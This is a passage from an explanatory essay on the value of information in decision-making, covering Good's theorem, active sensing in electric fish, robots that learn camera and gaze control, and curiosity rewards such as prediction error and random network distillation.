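In the first three rows, a robot that chooses the door indicated by the look finds the battery 80% of the time, while a robot that ignores the look finds it as often as the door it initially considered most probable is correct. The value of the look is the difference between these two success rates, or zero if the initially most probable door has a probability of 0.8 or more.

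The robot can compare these values directly with the cost of looking, so it doesn't need the exchange rate $\lambda$ between bits and seconds. If a look costs 0.2, the robot should look at even odds but not at 70 to 30. If the battery were worth 10, the same looks would provide the same number of bits but be worth 3 and 1, so the robot should take both.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

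None of the values in the table is negative, and this holds generally. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information cannot lower the expected reward of an ideal Bayesian decision-maker. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the idea back to a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage and to two unpublished pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

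The proof takes three lines. With $b(s)$ for the agent's belief and $R(s,a)$ for the reward of action $a$ in state $s$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_o P(o)\max_a \sum_s b(s \mid o)\,R(s,a) &= \sum_o \max_a \sum_s P(o \mid s)\,b(s)\,R(s,a) \\
&\ge \max_a \sum_o \sum_s P(o \mid s)\,b(s)\,R(s,a) \\
&= \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is Bayes' rule. In the second, the left side uses the best action for each observation, while the right side uses a single action for all of them, so the right side cannot be higher. The third line holds because the probabilities of the observations add up to one. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes the inequality as comparing an average of maxima with the maximum of an average. Intuitively, an agent that has looked can still do whatever it would have done without looking. The two sides are equal when one action is best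 after every possible observation, as with the wall colour.

The word "ideal" covers several conditions. Skyrms points out that the look must carry no penalty and must leave the world as it was. His example of a look that changes the world comes from a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry for Abbott, lights it to check that it is dry. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. And "expected" means expected by the agent's own probabilities. If the robot's 80% look is right only 40% of the time, following it wins 0.4 on average, while guessing wins 0.5.

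Skyrms shows that the theorem holds even when the agent doesn't learn any definite fact. The agent only has to regard the coming change in its beliefs as real learning, meaning that if it found out now what it was going to believe, it would adopt that belief immediately.

Schwarz grants the assumptions about rational updating and still finds cases in which free information does harm. Learning who the villain is makes a crime novel less enjoyable. In another case, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence, and puts a dollar in that box. Someone else hands you a note naming the box with the dollar, and you are 90% confident it is right. If you don't read the note, you can expect the whole dollar, because the psychologist knows your habits. If you read it, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents.

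Skyrms and Schwarz agree that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an action partly as evidence about the world. Skyrms argues that the proof can be repaired for causal decision theory, which values an action by what it would bring about, but Schwarz doubts it. The dispute matters little in the example of the camera and two doors, because nobody placed the battery by predicting what the robot would do. It could matter more among competing agents that model one another.

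### Counting information without rewarding it

Real looks take time and energy, and some disturb what they measure. A POMDP allows for this by treating a look as one more action, with its own cost and its own effects on the world. The value of information then turns up inside the ordinary calculation of future reward. Let $\bar b_a$ be the belief that the agent would hold after action $a$ if it received no observation. The expected reward of taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, with $t$ steps left, is

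$$Q_t(b,a) = \sum_s R(s,a)\,b(s) + \gamma V_{t-1}(\bar b_a) + \gamma\Big[\sum_{o'} \eta(o' \mid b,a)\,V_{t-1}(b') - V_{t-1}(\bar b_a)\Big]$$

This is the usual POMDP equation with $\gamma V_{t-1}(\bar b_a)$ added and subtracted. The bracket is the value of information, the difference between the agent's expected future value with the observation and without it. It is never negative, for the same reason as in Good's proof. Under an optimal policy, the agent senses whenever the discounted bracket makes up for the reward it gives up by sensing, so sensing needs no separate reward term.

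Adding a separate bonus for information would count the information twice. At even odds the 80% look is worth 0.30, so a robot should not look if doing so reduces its reward by 0.35. A bonus of 0.5 per bit raises the look's apparent worth by 0.139, to 0.439, so the robot looks and loses 0.05 on average each time. The same bonus makes reading the wall colour worth 1.5, which is more than the battery.

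Control theorists met the same problem around 1960, when the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described dual control, in which a controller has to steer a system and also probe it to find out how it responds. An example shows why probing needs no reward of its own. A cart stands 1 metre from its target. Setting a lever to $u$ moves the cart $u$ metres, but the controller doesn't know in which direction, and both are equally likely. The controller makes two moves, and the cost after each is the squared distance from the target.

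The expected cost after the first move is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+u)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-u)^2 = 1 + u^2$$

A controller that plans one move at a time therefore leaves the lever alone, learns nothing, and leaves it alone again, for a total cost of 2. A controller that plans both moves sets the lever to 0.1, even though it minimises only distance. This raises the expected cost of the first move to 1.01 but shows which way the cart goes, so the second move takes the cart to the target, and the total cost is 1.01.

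Many engineered controllers never have to act in order to sense better. Under the separation principle, if a system is linear, its noise is Gaussian and its costs are quadratic, engineers can design the state estimator separately from the feedback controller without losing performance. *An observability result related to active sensing* (Sontag, Biswas and Cowan, 2022) explains that the best estimator does not depend on the costs, and the best feedback does not depend on the noise. The principle fails for sensors that respond only to change, and most animals have sensors of roughly that kind.

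### Why a fish cannot hold still

Lamperski and colleagues work mainly with the glass knifefish, the electric fish that Chen and colleagues tracked in a moving shelter. Its long ribbon fin drives it forwards and backwards almost equally well, so it can stay inside the shelter by moving along a line. Receptors in its skin respond to changes in its electric field and filter out a constant background. Sensors that adapt this way can cover a very wide range of intensities, but they stop responding when nothing changes.

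In the simplest version of the model, Sontag and colleagues write

$$\dot x = z, \qquad \dot z = -z + u, \qquad y = \frac{d}{dt}s(x) = \gamma(x)\,z$$

where $x$ is the fish's position, $z$ its velocity and $u$ the push from its fin. The term $-z$ is the drag of the water. The strength of the stimulus at position $x$ is $s(x)$, its slope there is $\gamma(x)$, and $y$ is what the sensor picks up.

When the fish is at rest, $z$ is zero, so $y$ is zero wherever the fish is, and the sensor can't distinguish the right place from a wrong one. Control theorists call a state observable if it can be worked out from the measurements, so a resting fish's position is not observable. Small movements do not help if the controller uses the usual linear approximation, which treats the slope as constant, because the reading then depends only on speed.

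Sontag and colleagues turn this into a short proof that no feedback from such a sensor can settle the fish at one chosen point. The controller may have a memory, which it updates from the readings, and it computes each push from the memory and the current reading. If a controller could settle the fish at the target, then once the fish was at rest there, the reading would be zero, the memory would have stopped changing, and the push would be zero. If the fish were instead at rest 5 centimetres away, with the same memory in the controller, the reading would again be zero, so the memory would not change, the push would be zero and the fish would stay where it was. The same is true at every other position, so the controller can't be relied on to bring a displaced fish back to the target.

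Movement solves this problem because the reading then depends on the local slope of the stimulus. If the stimulus grows with the square of position, its slope is $2x$, so a fish moving at 1 centimetre per second senses a signal of 6 at the 3-centimetre mark and 10 at the 5-centimetre mark. If it knows its speed, it can work out its position. Sontag and colleagues prove that, for any two states of the fish, some movement will distinguish them if and only if the pattern of slopes never repeats. An endless row of identical stripes doesn't meet this condition, because positions one stripe apart give the same readings however the fish moves. Neither does a stimulus that rises evenly, because its slope is the same everywhere.

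What the fish has to minimise, in the account by Lamperski and colleagues, is

$$\text{cost} = (\text{error from goal}) + R \times (\text{control effort})$$

where $R$ sets the weight of effort. Neither part measures information. The fish still has to move in order to stay near its target, even though each movement takes it off the target and uses energy. The cart needed only one nudge, because the lever's direction did not change afterwards. A fish in moving water has to keep nudging.

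Lamperski and colleagues call these sensing movements an "inescapable" consequence of feedback control in biological systems. The mathematics supports that word when the animal's only guide to its position is a sensor that completely blocks constant signals. A single sensor that reports absolute position would remove the need for the movements, and they acknowledge that engineers usually use one. A self-driving car can have cameras pointing in every direction, while a human driver has to check the mirrors and look over a shoulder. The proof also doesn't establish how much movement is needed. Sontag and colleagues say that nobody has yet characterised which movements make the position observable enough to be useful.

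### Bursts of sensing in electric fish

Real knifefish do not make sensing movements all the time. For *Mode switching in organisms for solving explore-vs-exploit problems* (2023), Biswas, Lamperski and colleagues filmed five of them in a plastic tube that stayed still for 40 seconds. They ran 7 to 10 trials per fish in near-darkness (about 0.3 lux) and another 7 to 10 in bright light (about 80 lux). Holding position in a still tube takes only small corrections, so the researchers attributed any large movement to sensing.

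The fish alternated between slow corrections and fast bursts forwards or backwards. They spent over 1.7 times as much of each trial in the slow mode with the lights on as in the dark, and they switched modes more often in the dark. Both differences were statistically significant in every fish. In the recordings presented as typical, one fish made 48 fast movements in the dark and 13 in the light.

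Weakening either vision or the electric sense seems to make the fish move in bursts more often. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the recordings in which Chen and colleagues had jammed the fish's electric sense, and found the same change in the pattern of speeds. All of those trials took place in darkness, so the difference must come from the jamming rather than the light. This counts against the explanation that a fish dashes about in the dark because it is restless.

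One of their predictions failed, because poor sensing brought the distribution of velocities closer to a bell curve instead of further from one. In good light, the slow corrections give the distribution a sharp peak near zero, and the bursts give it broad shoulders. The bursts alone follow something close to a bell curve, so the peak stands out less as bursts become more frequent. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, though their simulations later reproduced the trend.

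Biswas and colleagues then looked at published data on ten more species, including people standing upright, bats moving their ears, hawkmoths feeling flowers with the proboscis, and two kinds of amoeba. All of them had the peak and the broad shoulders. The researchers could study the effect of a weaker signal in only some of these species, and the model's physics does not apply to amoebae, which are too small for inertia to matter. They call the shape a signature of switching but do not claim that it is proof. Two modes may also be too few. *Sensory Cues Modulate Smooth Pursuit and Active Sensing Movements* divides the extra movements of the same species into wiggles, scanning, drift and resets, and dividing them by speed alone would probably group drift with the slow corrections.

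To find out how switching might help, Biswas and colleagues simulated a fish with a sensor that responds only to change. They subjected it to random disturbances and tested three controllers. The first added no sensing movement and tracked its target poorly. The second added random pushes all the time, which control engineers call persistent excitation. The third monitored the uncertainty in its position estimate, started the random pushes when the uncertainty rose above an upper threshold, and stopped them when it fell below a lower one.

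With well-chosen thresholds, the switching controller had a lower tracking error than the best version of persistent excitation and used substantially less effort. The results are averages over 300 simulations for each setting. Part of the advantage comes from the set-up. A switching controller with very low thresholds never stops pushing and so becomes persistent excitation, which means the best switching controller could hardly do worse. Beyond that, the simulations show that most of the benefit of sensing remains when the pushes come in bursts, and that pushing harder eventually makes tracking worse.

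These results count against one information-driven model more than against information goals in general. Simulated ergodic search, which Chen and colleagues had fitted to the same species, produces continuous movement. Biswas and colleagues report that its velocity distribution changes in the opposite direction from the fish's when the signal weakens. They suggest adding bursts to the model and do not propose abandoning it.

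Lamperski and colleagues also concede that the view that animals move to gain information is "certainly not incorrect", though they call it incomplete. An animal could search for food by infotaxis while making smaller sensing movements just to stay on course. The task can also be to find something out. Their argument therefore leaves open whether a particular animal has an information goal.

### Why engineers add a bonus anyway

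Many working robots have a bonus for information in their objectives, which is odd if task reward already covers everything. The usual defence is that no robot can carry out the calculation that would make the bonus unnecessary. For the simulated fish, Biswas and colleagues wrote down the exact objective to minimise, then explained why nobody can minimise it. The best controller would need the full probability distribution over position and velocity given every past reading. There is no tractable way to compute that distribution with this kind of sensor, so they turned to rules of thumb.

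The two doors show how a short-sighted planner can miss a useful series of looks. At odds of 95 to 5, one look with 80% accuracy is worth nothing. Two looks are worth nothing either, because two readings for the unlikely door still leave the other one ahead, at 19 to 16. Three readings for the unlikely door, with independent errors, raise its probability to 0.77, and the robot should switch. The option of taking up to three looks is worth 0.018. A robot that stops at the first reading for the likely door takes 1.3 looks on average, so if each look subtracts 0.01, it still gains 0.005 overall. A planner that evaluates one look at a time never takes the first, because that look adds nothing by itself and subtracts 0.01.

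A bonus of 0.2 per bit fixes this by rewarding the short-sighted planner for progress towards a decision beyond its planning horizon. The first look gains 0.056 bits, for a bonus of 0.011, just enough to make the look worthwhile. If the reading favours the likely door, another look would gain only 0.015 bits, so the robot stops looking. If it favours the unlikely door, another look would gain 0.165 bits, so the robot looks again.

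The weight has to suit the problem, though, because at 0.1 per bit the robot never looks. At 0.2 per bit, it earns 0.6 for reading the wall colour, so the designer also has to restrict the bonus to bits about the doors. Both choices require knowledge of the task, so the score depends on the task even though it seems to concern only information.

Lamperski and colleagues compare the fish with a gambler at a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit. The gambler cares only about money, but has to play a machine to learn what it pays. A standard method, the upper confidence bound, plays the machine with the highest value of

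$$\text{average payout so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $t$ is the total number of plays and $n$ the number on that machine. Take one machine that has paid 0.6 on average over 100 plays, and another that has paid 0.5 over 4. They score about 0.9 and 2.0, so the gambler tries the second. The square root is a bonus for ignorance, and it shrinks as the plays add up. In the example that Lamperski and colleagues simulate, the payouts change after 200 rounds. Their version of the method, which counts only recent plays, starts exploring again and moves from the second machine to the third.

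The gambler's method therefore includes an information term, although the gambler's reward does not. Similarly, the switching controller for the fish responds to its own uncertainty while minimizing a cost that leaves uncertainty out. One way to tell whether an information term is a goal or a substitute for exact planning is to ask whether the designer would keep it given unlimited computing power. An engineer who only wanted batteries would plan exactly and delete the bonus. The answer may be different for curiosity rewards, which some designers give to agents that have no outside task.

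### When information is the task

A robot that maps a building for somebody else is harder to fit into this picture. No arrangement of the walls is better than another, and the robot may only have to hand the map over. Its goal is an accurate belief at the end, which a standard POMDP cannot reward because its rewards depend on states and actions. The expected reward of a 50-50 belief is always halfway between the rewards of the two certainties, whereas negative entropy is 0 at either certainty and −1 bit at 50-50.

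In 2010 Mauricio Araya-López and colleagues proposed an extension, the rho-POMDP, whose reward $\rho(b,a)$ can depend on the belief itself. For the mapping robot it might be

$$\rho(b,a) = -H(b) - c(a)$$

where $H(b)$ is the entropy of the belief and $c(a)$ the cost of the action. The agent still plans by working backwards from the last step, with $\rho$ in place of the usual expected reward. Inside this objective information is a final goal.

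Someone who thinks that sensing always serves a task can answer that the mapping robot does have a task, which is to report. Suppose it announces a probability $q(s)$ for each possible state and receives a score of $\log_2 q(s)$ for the state that turns out to be true. Its expected score is highest when it announces its actual belief $b$, and that score is $-H(b)$. At even odds on the two doors, the robot's expected score is −1. After the 80% look it is −0.722, so the look is worth 0.278, the same as its information gain. Information gain is therefore the value of information for an agent whose task is to state probabilities and which is scored by this rule.

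The answer works, but it moves the purpose from the robot to whoever wanted the map. The architect who ordered it may need it to place a staircase, but the robot's objective doesn't include the staircase. The robot would give a cupboard and a stairwell equal priority if measuring each offered the same number of bits. Whether a goal that comes from someone else can also be the robot's own is a separate question.

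Rewards on beliefs can also favour ignorance. Schwarz describes a crime reader who enjoys the book more while the villain is unknown, which is a reward for high entropy. Good's theorem carries over to a rho-POMDP only if becoming more certain does not lower the reward on average, which is true of negative entropy but not of suspense.

An agent may also have to learn things now for tasks that nobody has given it yet. Dou and colleagues argue that when a language-model agent serves the same people over a long period, no current task determines which information matters. Repeated failures after an interface changes show that a procedure is out of date, although a single failed step does not, and an agent that looks only at what its present task requires may not connect those failures. Their proposal is conceptual, and they describe this gap in agent design without measuring its effects.

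Value of information can cover later tasks if the agent has probabilities for them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that tomorrow's job will be to match the paint on the wall, and that getting it right is worth 1. A robot that hadn't seen the wall would pick the right one of eight colours an eighth of the time. Reading the colour today is then worth 0.1 × 7/8, or about 0.09, instead of nothing. The calculation is easy once someone has supplied the 10%. When nobody can say what the later tasks will be, a designer may instead reward information in general, which will lead the robot to read the wall along with everything else.

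## Robots that learn where to look

Many current robots use a neural network trained to move the camera along with the arms. They use neither an exact plan nor a bonus for information, and the network never calculates how many bits of information a look will provide. Some networks learn by copying recorded human head movements. Others learn from a reward for looks that help the arm do its job. The network may also be a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands, including commands to move the camera.

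### Copying people's head movements

*Vision in Action* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a robot with three arms. Two handle objects, and the third is a neck that carries a phone as the robot's camera. A person operates the robot through a headset that shows only what this camera has captured, so they have to move the robot's head to see into a bag. A network trained on 125 to 260 such demonstrations per task learns to predict the operator's next arm and neck movements. If operators could see into the bag directly, they would have little reason to move the robot's head, and the network would have few such movements to copy. *ActiveUMI* (2025) applies the same idea but records demonstrations without a robot, by tracking the headset movements of a person who does the task.

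Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Act, Sense, Act*, object that such systems treat the head as one more joint and mostly learn a fixed sequence of movements. They describe active perception through two mechanisms. An information-seeking action, such as turning the head or opening a drawer, improves what the robot can sense. Decision branching makes the robot's next action depend on what it has observed so far. For example, it may scan until it sees a croissant and then hold its gaze there, or reach with its left hand because the croissant is on the left. A robot that always turned its head left and then reached for the same spot would use only the first mechanism.

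Their model learns first from people. Li, Qiao and colleagues took 800,000 samples, about 22 hours, from two public collections of first-person recordings that include cooking and bicycle repair. The samples give the positions of the head and both wrists. To make them usable on a wheeled humanoid robot, the researchers expressed every position relative to where the head was at the start of the recording, and reduced each hand to a single number, the gap between thumb and fingers, which corresponds to the opening of a gripper. Training then has three stages:

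1. The model learns from the human recordings to judge whether a sub-task, such as finding an object, is complete. The researchers marked the boundaries by hand and counted the last three seconds of each sub-task as complete.
2. Still on human recordings, it also learns to predict head and hand movements.
3. It continues on recordings of the robot under human control, a little under an hour for each task.

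In the last two stages the model minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cog}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\|\hat v_i - v_i^*\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cog}}$ penalises wrong judgements about completion. In the sum, $\hat v_i$ is the model's output for one part of the movement, such as the rotation of the head, $v_i^*$ is the target computed from the recording, and the $\lambda$s are weights. No term measures uncertainty, and none rewards the robot for finding anything. When the robot runs, a confident judgement that the current sub-task is complete switches it to the next instruction. Its memory holds five images from the last five seconds and a record of its own recent positions.

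The researchers ran each of five tasks 30 times on the physical robot and repeated the trials with a version of the model without memory.

| Task | What the robot has to find out | Successes in 30 trials | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a croissant | Which side of the table it is on | 28 | 8 |
| Throw away two cans | Where in the room the bin is | 22 | 15 |
| Fetch a bottle from a cabinet | Which shelf it is on | 18 | 12 |
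| Find a cylinder under a bowl | Which of two bowls hides it | 27 | 9 |
| Put a ring on a peg | Whether the peg must come closer first | 30 | 17 |

The full model succeeded in 83.3% of trials, while four existing methods managed between 2.7% and 16.7%. All four could move the head, so none is a passive baseline, but two of them mostly turned it the same way every time and succeeded when the target happened to be there. The four methods had learned from four times as much robot data as the full model, but no human data. With the same training data as those methods, the new model reached 42.7%, and adding the human recordings raised this to 87.3%. The recordings also cut the average search time from 329 to 93 seconds, which suggests that they improved the searching as well as the grasping, although a failed search counted as 1,000 seconds.

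Some of the searching follows a fixed order set by the demonstrations. Operators always turned the robot clockwise to look for the bin in the can task, and always lifted the right-hand bowl first in the cylinder task. The cylinder was under each bowl about equally often, so lifting either one yields about one bit of information, and a planner that computes information gain would score them equally. A robot that copies the operators well will start with the right-hand bowl because they did.

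The robot's learned behavior is still more flexible than a recorded routine. In a ten-minute test with grasping switched off, Li, Qiao and colleagues took the croissant away, and the robot kept scanning. After they put it back, the robot fixed its gaze on the croissant once it came into view. When they removed it again, the robot resumed scanning.

### Rewarding the eye for helping the hand

Copying requires somebody to record where people look. Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Eye, Robot*, avoid this with a camera that swivels like an eyeball at the base of a robot arm. While people demonstrated the tasks, a 360-degree camera stood in the eye's place, so the researchers could later work out what the eye would have seen in any direction. Two networks then train together on the recordings. The eye network chooses where to look, and the hand network tries to predict the demonstrated arm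 movement from the resulting view. The eye's reward is

$$r = -\,d(A_{\text{predicted}},\,A_{\text{demonstrated}})$$

where $d$ is the Fréchet distance, a measure of how far apart two paths run.

Suppose the demonstrator reaches for a towel that is equally likely to be 20 centimetres to the left or to the right of the middle. If the towel is out of view, the prediction is off by 20 centimetres on average, whether the hand network guesses a side or aims between them. If the towel is in view, the error can fall to zero, which would improve the eye's reward by 20 centimetres. Kerr and colleagues found that the eye learned to search for the towel and then look at the bucket where the towel had to go.

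This reward measures how well the hand network imitates, not whether the robot succeeds, because during training the arm follows the recording whatever the eye does. If the hand network output probabilities and were scored in the same way as the mapping robot's reported belief, the eye's reward would be information gain about the demonstrator's next movement. Unlike general curiosity, this reward is limited to one unknown, the next useful movement.

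*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to finer work, such as putting a straw through the hole in a lid. The stereo camera doesn't move. Instead, software simulates two turning eyes by warping the camera's images, and keeps the most detail at the centre of each view. The gaze network is first trained with a reward for centring objects from a list that people prepared for each task. A second network then learns when to look at each object, using a separate reward based on the hand's accuracy.

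Over seven physical tasks, the robot succeeded in 66.5% of trials. A policy that received the same stereo images but could not control its gaze succeeded in 27%, and one with a single fixed view and cameras on both wrists succeeded in 52%. With brightly coloured distractors on the table, the robot with gaze control made the right first grasp in 56 of 75 trials, compared with 35 for the policy with wrist cameras. However, the robot with gaze control finished the task in only 17 of those 75 trials.

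Some of the robot's glances do not seem to gather information. While handling a marker pen, it sometimes looked at a pencil pouch that had been roughly straight ahead in every demonstration. Hari and colleagues suggest that the pouch was an anchor. Their system describes hand movements relative to the point of gaze, and when they removed this feature in simulation, success dropped by 21 percentage points, to the level of the policy without gaze control. In those tests, gaze helped by giving the hand a reference point, a benefit that measures of information gain do not capture.

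### Adding camera control to a vision-language-action model

Vision-language-action models usually learn from demonstrations that begin with an ordinary view of the scene. In *Look Before You Act*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a module that moves the wrist camera to a better view before the model takes over. In 40 simulated tasks with randomly shifted starting positions, adding the module reduced the success rate of π0.5, one such model, from 46.3% to 11.5%. Although the view was better, the model had not learned to act from the position where the module left the arm.

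Geng and colleagues then made new demonstrations from their existing ones. They moved the simulated arm to the position the module chose, connected that position to a nearby point early in an existing demonstration, and replayed the rest. Of 2,000 attempts, 1,736 still succeeded, and they retrained the model on those. The success rate rose to 72.7%. In tests on physical robots, where obstacles stood in front of the apples the robot had to handle, the retrained system succeeded in 83 of 90 trials. The original model succeeded in 35 without the module and 17 with it.

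*ActiveScale* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model move the camera with a third arm throughout the task. The model was trained on more than 1,000 hours of human and robot recordings and succeeded in 70% of 100 physical trials, compared with 30% for π0.5. Giving it earlier images improved some tasks and worsened others, until Zhou and colleagues also trained it to work out where the camera was when it took each image. None of their comparisons used a fixed camera.

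### What the training signals say about purpose

Robots can learn to search, switch their gaze and hold it on a target without being rewarded for gaining information. This favours the instrumental view, since a designer doesn't have to make information a final goal to get a robot that looks around. None of these experiments compared training with and without an information bonus, so a bonus might still have helped.

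The eye that learns from the hand's errors is stronger evidence of active perception than the robot that imitates people. Nobody showed the eye where or when to look, and in that part of the training, it was rewarded only for looks that helped the hand. In their survey, Li and colleagues count an action as active perception only if the system selects it partly for its expected effect on later visual evidence. A robot that copies looks may not meet this definition, because it may not share the demonstrator's reason for looking. The operators may have looked into the bag to find a banana, out of curiosity, or because the instructions said so, and the network would learn the same movement.

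### Testing whether the looking caused the success

As with the scanning planners, a better result alone doesn't show that the choice of views caused it, because a new system may also have more data, a longer memory or sharper images. To isolate the effect of that choice, an experimenter has to change only the views.

One way to test whether moving the camera helps is to train a second policy on the same demonstrations, using a fixed camera. *TAVIS* (2026), a benchmark, makes this possible by recording a moving head camera and a fixed camera at the same time. In its tests of head movement, the fixed camera sees the whole workspace, so any advantage of the head camera can't come merely from showing places the fixed one misses. Retraining is essential. If the camera were just frozen on a robot that had learned with a moving one, success might fall because the view was unfamiliar, as it did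 when Geng and colleagues improved the view without retraining.

An experimenter could also replay the camera movements from another trial. The robot would then move its head as much as before, but not in response to what it saw. If the croissant is on the left half the time, a replayed turn will often go to the wrong side. A robot that still did just as well would have benefited from varied views rather than from choosing them. Scrambling the order of the looks tests whether the sequence matters. It shouldn't matter much for a robot with a good memory that scans a still scene, but it should matter for one that has to see the straw before grasping it and the lid before inserting the straw.

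Xiong and colleagues compared a moving head camera with a fixed chest camera plus two wrist cameras, using the same demonstrations for both. The moving camera's success rate was higher by an average of 45 percentage points over three tasks. However, adding wrist cameras to the moving head camera lowered success by 18 points, so they may have lowered the fixed set-up's success too. If both set-ups have wrist cameras, the moving camera's advantage is about 27 points. The demonstrations also favoured the head camera, since the operators had seen the scene only through it.

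Hari and colleagues gave both policies in their comparison the same camera stream, but only one had a detailed image centre and gaze-relative movements. Removing just the detailed centre from their full system cut its success rate from 66.5% to 46.5%. *DAVIS* (2026), a system for humanoid robots that play football, includes a test with the head joints fixed, but the rewards and training schedule also changed. Another test, which is easier to interpret, compared learned head control with a simple rule that kept the head pointed at the ball's predicted position. The rule did about as well in penalty kicks, apparently because keeping a still ball in view was enough, but learned control was clearly better in dribbling.

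Geng and colleagues ran the cleanest of these controls, on ten simulated tasks. They kept the arm positions and the rest of each demonstration the same but trained the model on images from the default view. It succeeded in 54.6% of trials, compared with 78.2% for the model trained on the chosen views. The target was visible in 43.7% of the default images and 74.8% of the chosen ones. Training on random views gave 58.0%, though chosen views may have done better partly because they matched the ones the robot met later. Looking first also helps only when it can reveal something new. When the robot started from the benchmark's ordinary positions, the original model succeeded in 96.8% of trials across all 40 tasks and the retrained system in 96.6%.

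Random views come closest to the replay test, but neither Geng and colleagues, Hari and colleagues, nor Li, Qiao and colleagues replayed another trial's views or scrambled the order of looks. The robot with virtual eyes would suit both tests because software produces its gaze from a fixed camera. An experimenter could give it the gaze targets from another trial, or its own targets in a different order, without moving the camera.

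## Agents rewarded for learning, surprise or control

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define intrinsic motivation as doing something for the satisfaction it brings rather than for a separable outcome. A child who turns over stones to see what lives underneath is intrinsically motivated, unlike one who is paid for each stone. Machine learning borrowed the phrase but dropped satisfaction from the definition, leaving only a computed reward. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes how designers now derive an agent's behaviour from general features of the agent and its interaction with the world, instead of writing a separate reward for each task.

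Even in that sense, papers differ on which rewards count as intrinsic. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026), a research agenda, counts a reward as intrinsic if the agent can compute it from its own observations alone. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) requires the reward to depend on the agent's policy, so that it changes as the agent's habits change. A reward for having a full battery is intrinsic by the first definition, because a robot can read its own gauge, but not by the second, because the reward for a full battery is the same however the robot usually behaves.

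### The case for rewarding exploration directly

The eye that learned to find a towel did so to help a hand, but much exploration seems to have no such task behind it. Little and Sommer quote the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who thought it increasingly unlikely that exploration derives from hunger, thirst, pain or the fear of pain. Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite experiments in which rats preferred exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food, and monkeys gave up some of their juice reward for information that could not change what happened next. Such information has no value for a task, so monkeys that wanted only juice would not have given any up for it.

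The information can be a final goal for the monkey, rather than a means to an end, even if monkeys are curious because evolution favoured animals that learned useful things. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, compare curiosity to pain. An animal that touches fire feels pain and pulls away without working out how a burn would affect its chances of survival. Evolution has given it a signal that usually tracks survival.

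Engineers argue separately that a task reward may come too rarely to teach an agent anything. Suppose a lock opens after ten correct presses in a row, each on one of five buttons, and a wrong press resets it. An agent rewarded only for opening the lock has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by luck, which takes about 9.8 million attempts on average. Now suppose the agent can see how far it has got, remembers the presses that worked, and earns a reward for each new stage it reaches. It makes two wrong presses per stage on average, so it opens the lock in about 21 attempts.

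### Rewarding surprise

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first formal versions of artificial curiosity around 1990. In the simplest kind, the agent predicts what it will observe next, acts, and earns a reward equal to its error:

$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t) \rVert$$

Here $f$ is the agent's predictive model, $s_t$ is what it observes at time $t$, and $a_t$ is its action. The agent then trains $f$ on what happened. After it has opened a door fifty times, it predicts the result well, so the reward for opening that door shrinks and the agent moves on to something it predicts badly.

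Rewarding prediction error works as long as every error comes from ignorance. In the noisy-television problem, the agent finds a television that shows the result of a fair coin flip every second. Nobody can predict the flips, so the error never shrinks. If the agent measures surprise as $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the outcome, each flip yields $-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2}$ = 1 bit. Unexplored rooms yield less as they become familiar, so the agent eventually settles in front of the screen.

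In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried to avoid rewarding agents for irrelevant surprises. They trained one network to identify the action an agent had taken between two successive images. To do this, the network has to extract features of the image that the agent's actions affect, and its training doesn't encourage it to keep anything else. A second network predicts those features, and its prediction error is the agent's reward. A screen that flickers regardless of what the agent does doesn't help identify the action, so the features exclude it. The method fails if the agent has a remote control with a button that changes the channel at random, because the picture then helps identify the action and the agent can produce new surprises by pressing the button.

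Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids predicting the future altogether. It uses two networks:

1. A target network $g$ with random weights, which never change, turns each observation into a list of numbers.
2. A predictor network $\hat g$ learns to reproduce that list for the observations the agent has met.
3. The reward is the remaining error, $r_t = \lVert \hat g(s_{t+1}) - g(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$.

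The predictor learns to match the target's outputs, which are arbitrary. It is accurate only for observations like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates that the agent has found something new. The target always gives the same output for the same picture, so randomness in the target can't keep the error high. The coin-flip screen has only two pictures, heads and tails, and the reward disappears once the predictor has learned both. A screen of random static is harder to learn because even with only 100 black or white dots it has about $10^{30}$ possible pictures, and the agent will practically never see the same one twice. The reward falls only if the predictor generalizes from the patterns of static it has seen to new ones.

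### Rewarding what the agent learns

A better reward for a curious agent would depend on how much it learns from a surprise. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the coin on the screen is fair, and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first flip is completely unpredictable to the agent, so it has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent knew the bias, the flip would still have an entropy of 0.721 bits on average. The difference, 0.279 bits, is how much the agent can expect to learn about the bias from the flip.

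The expected gain falls to 0.197 bits for the second flip, 0.058 bits after five heads and five tails, and 0.007 bits after fifty of each. Before the first flip, the agent can expect to learn only about 2.7 bits about the coin's bias from the first hundred flips combined. If the coin is fair, an agent rewarded for surprise collects at least 100 bits on average from the same flips and can expect another bit from each flip after that.

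Little and Sommer built agents that explored on this principle. Each agent had to learn, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. They define its missing information as the total distance between its estimates and the true probabilities:

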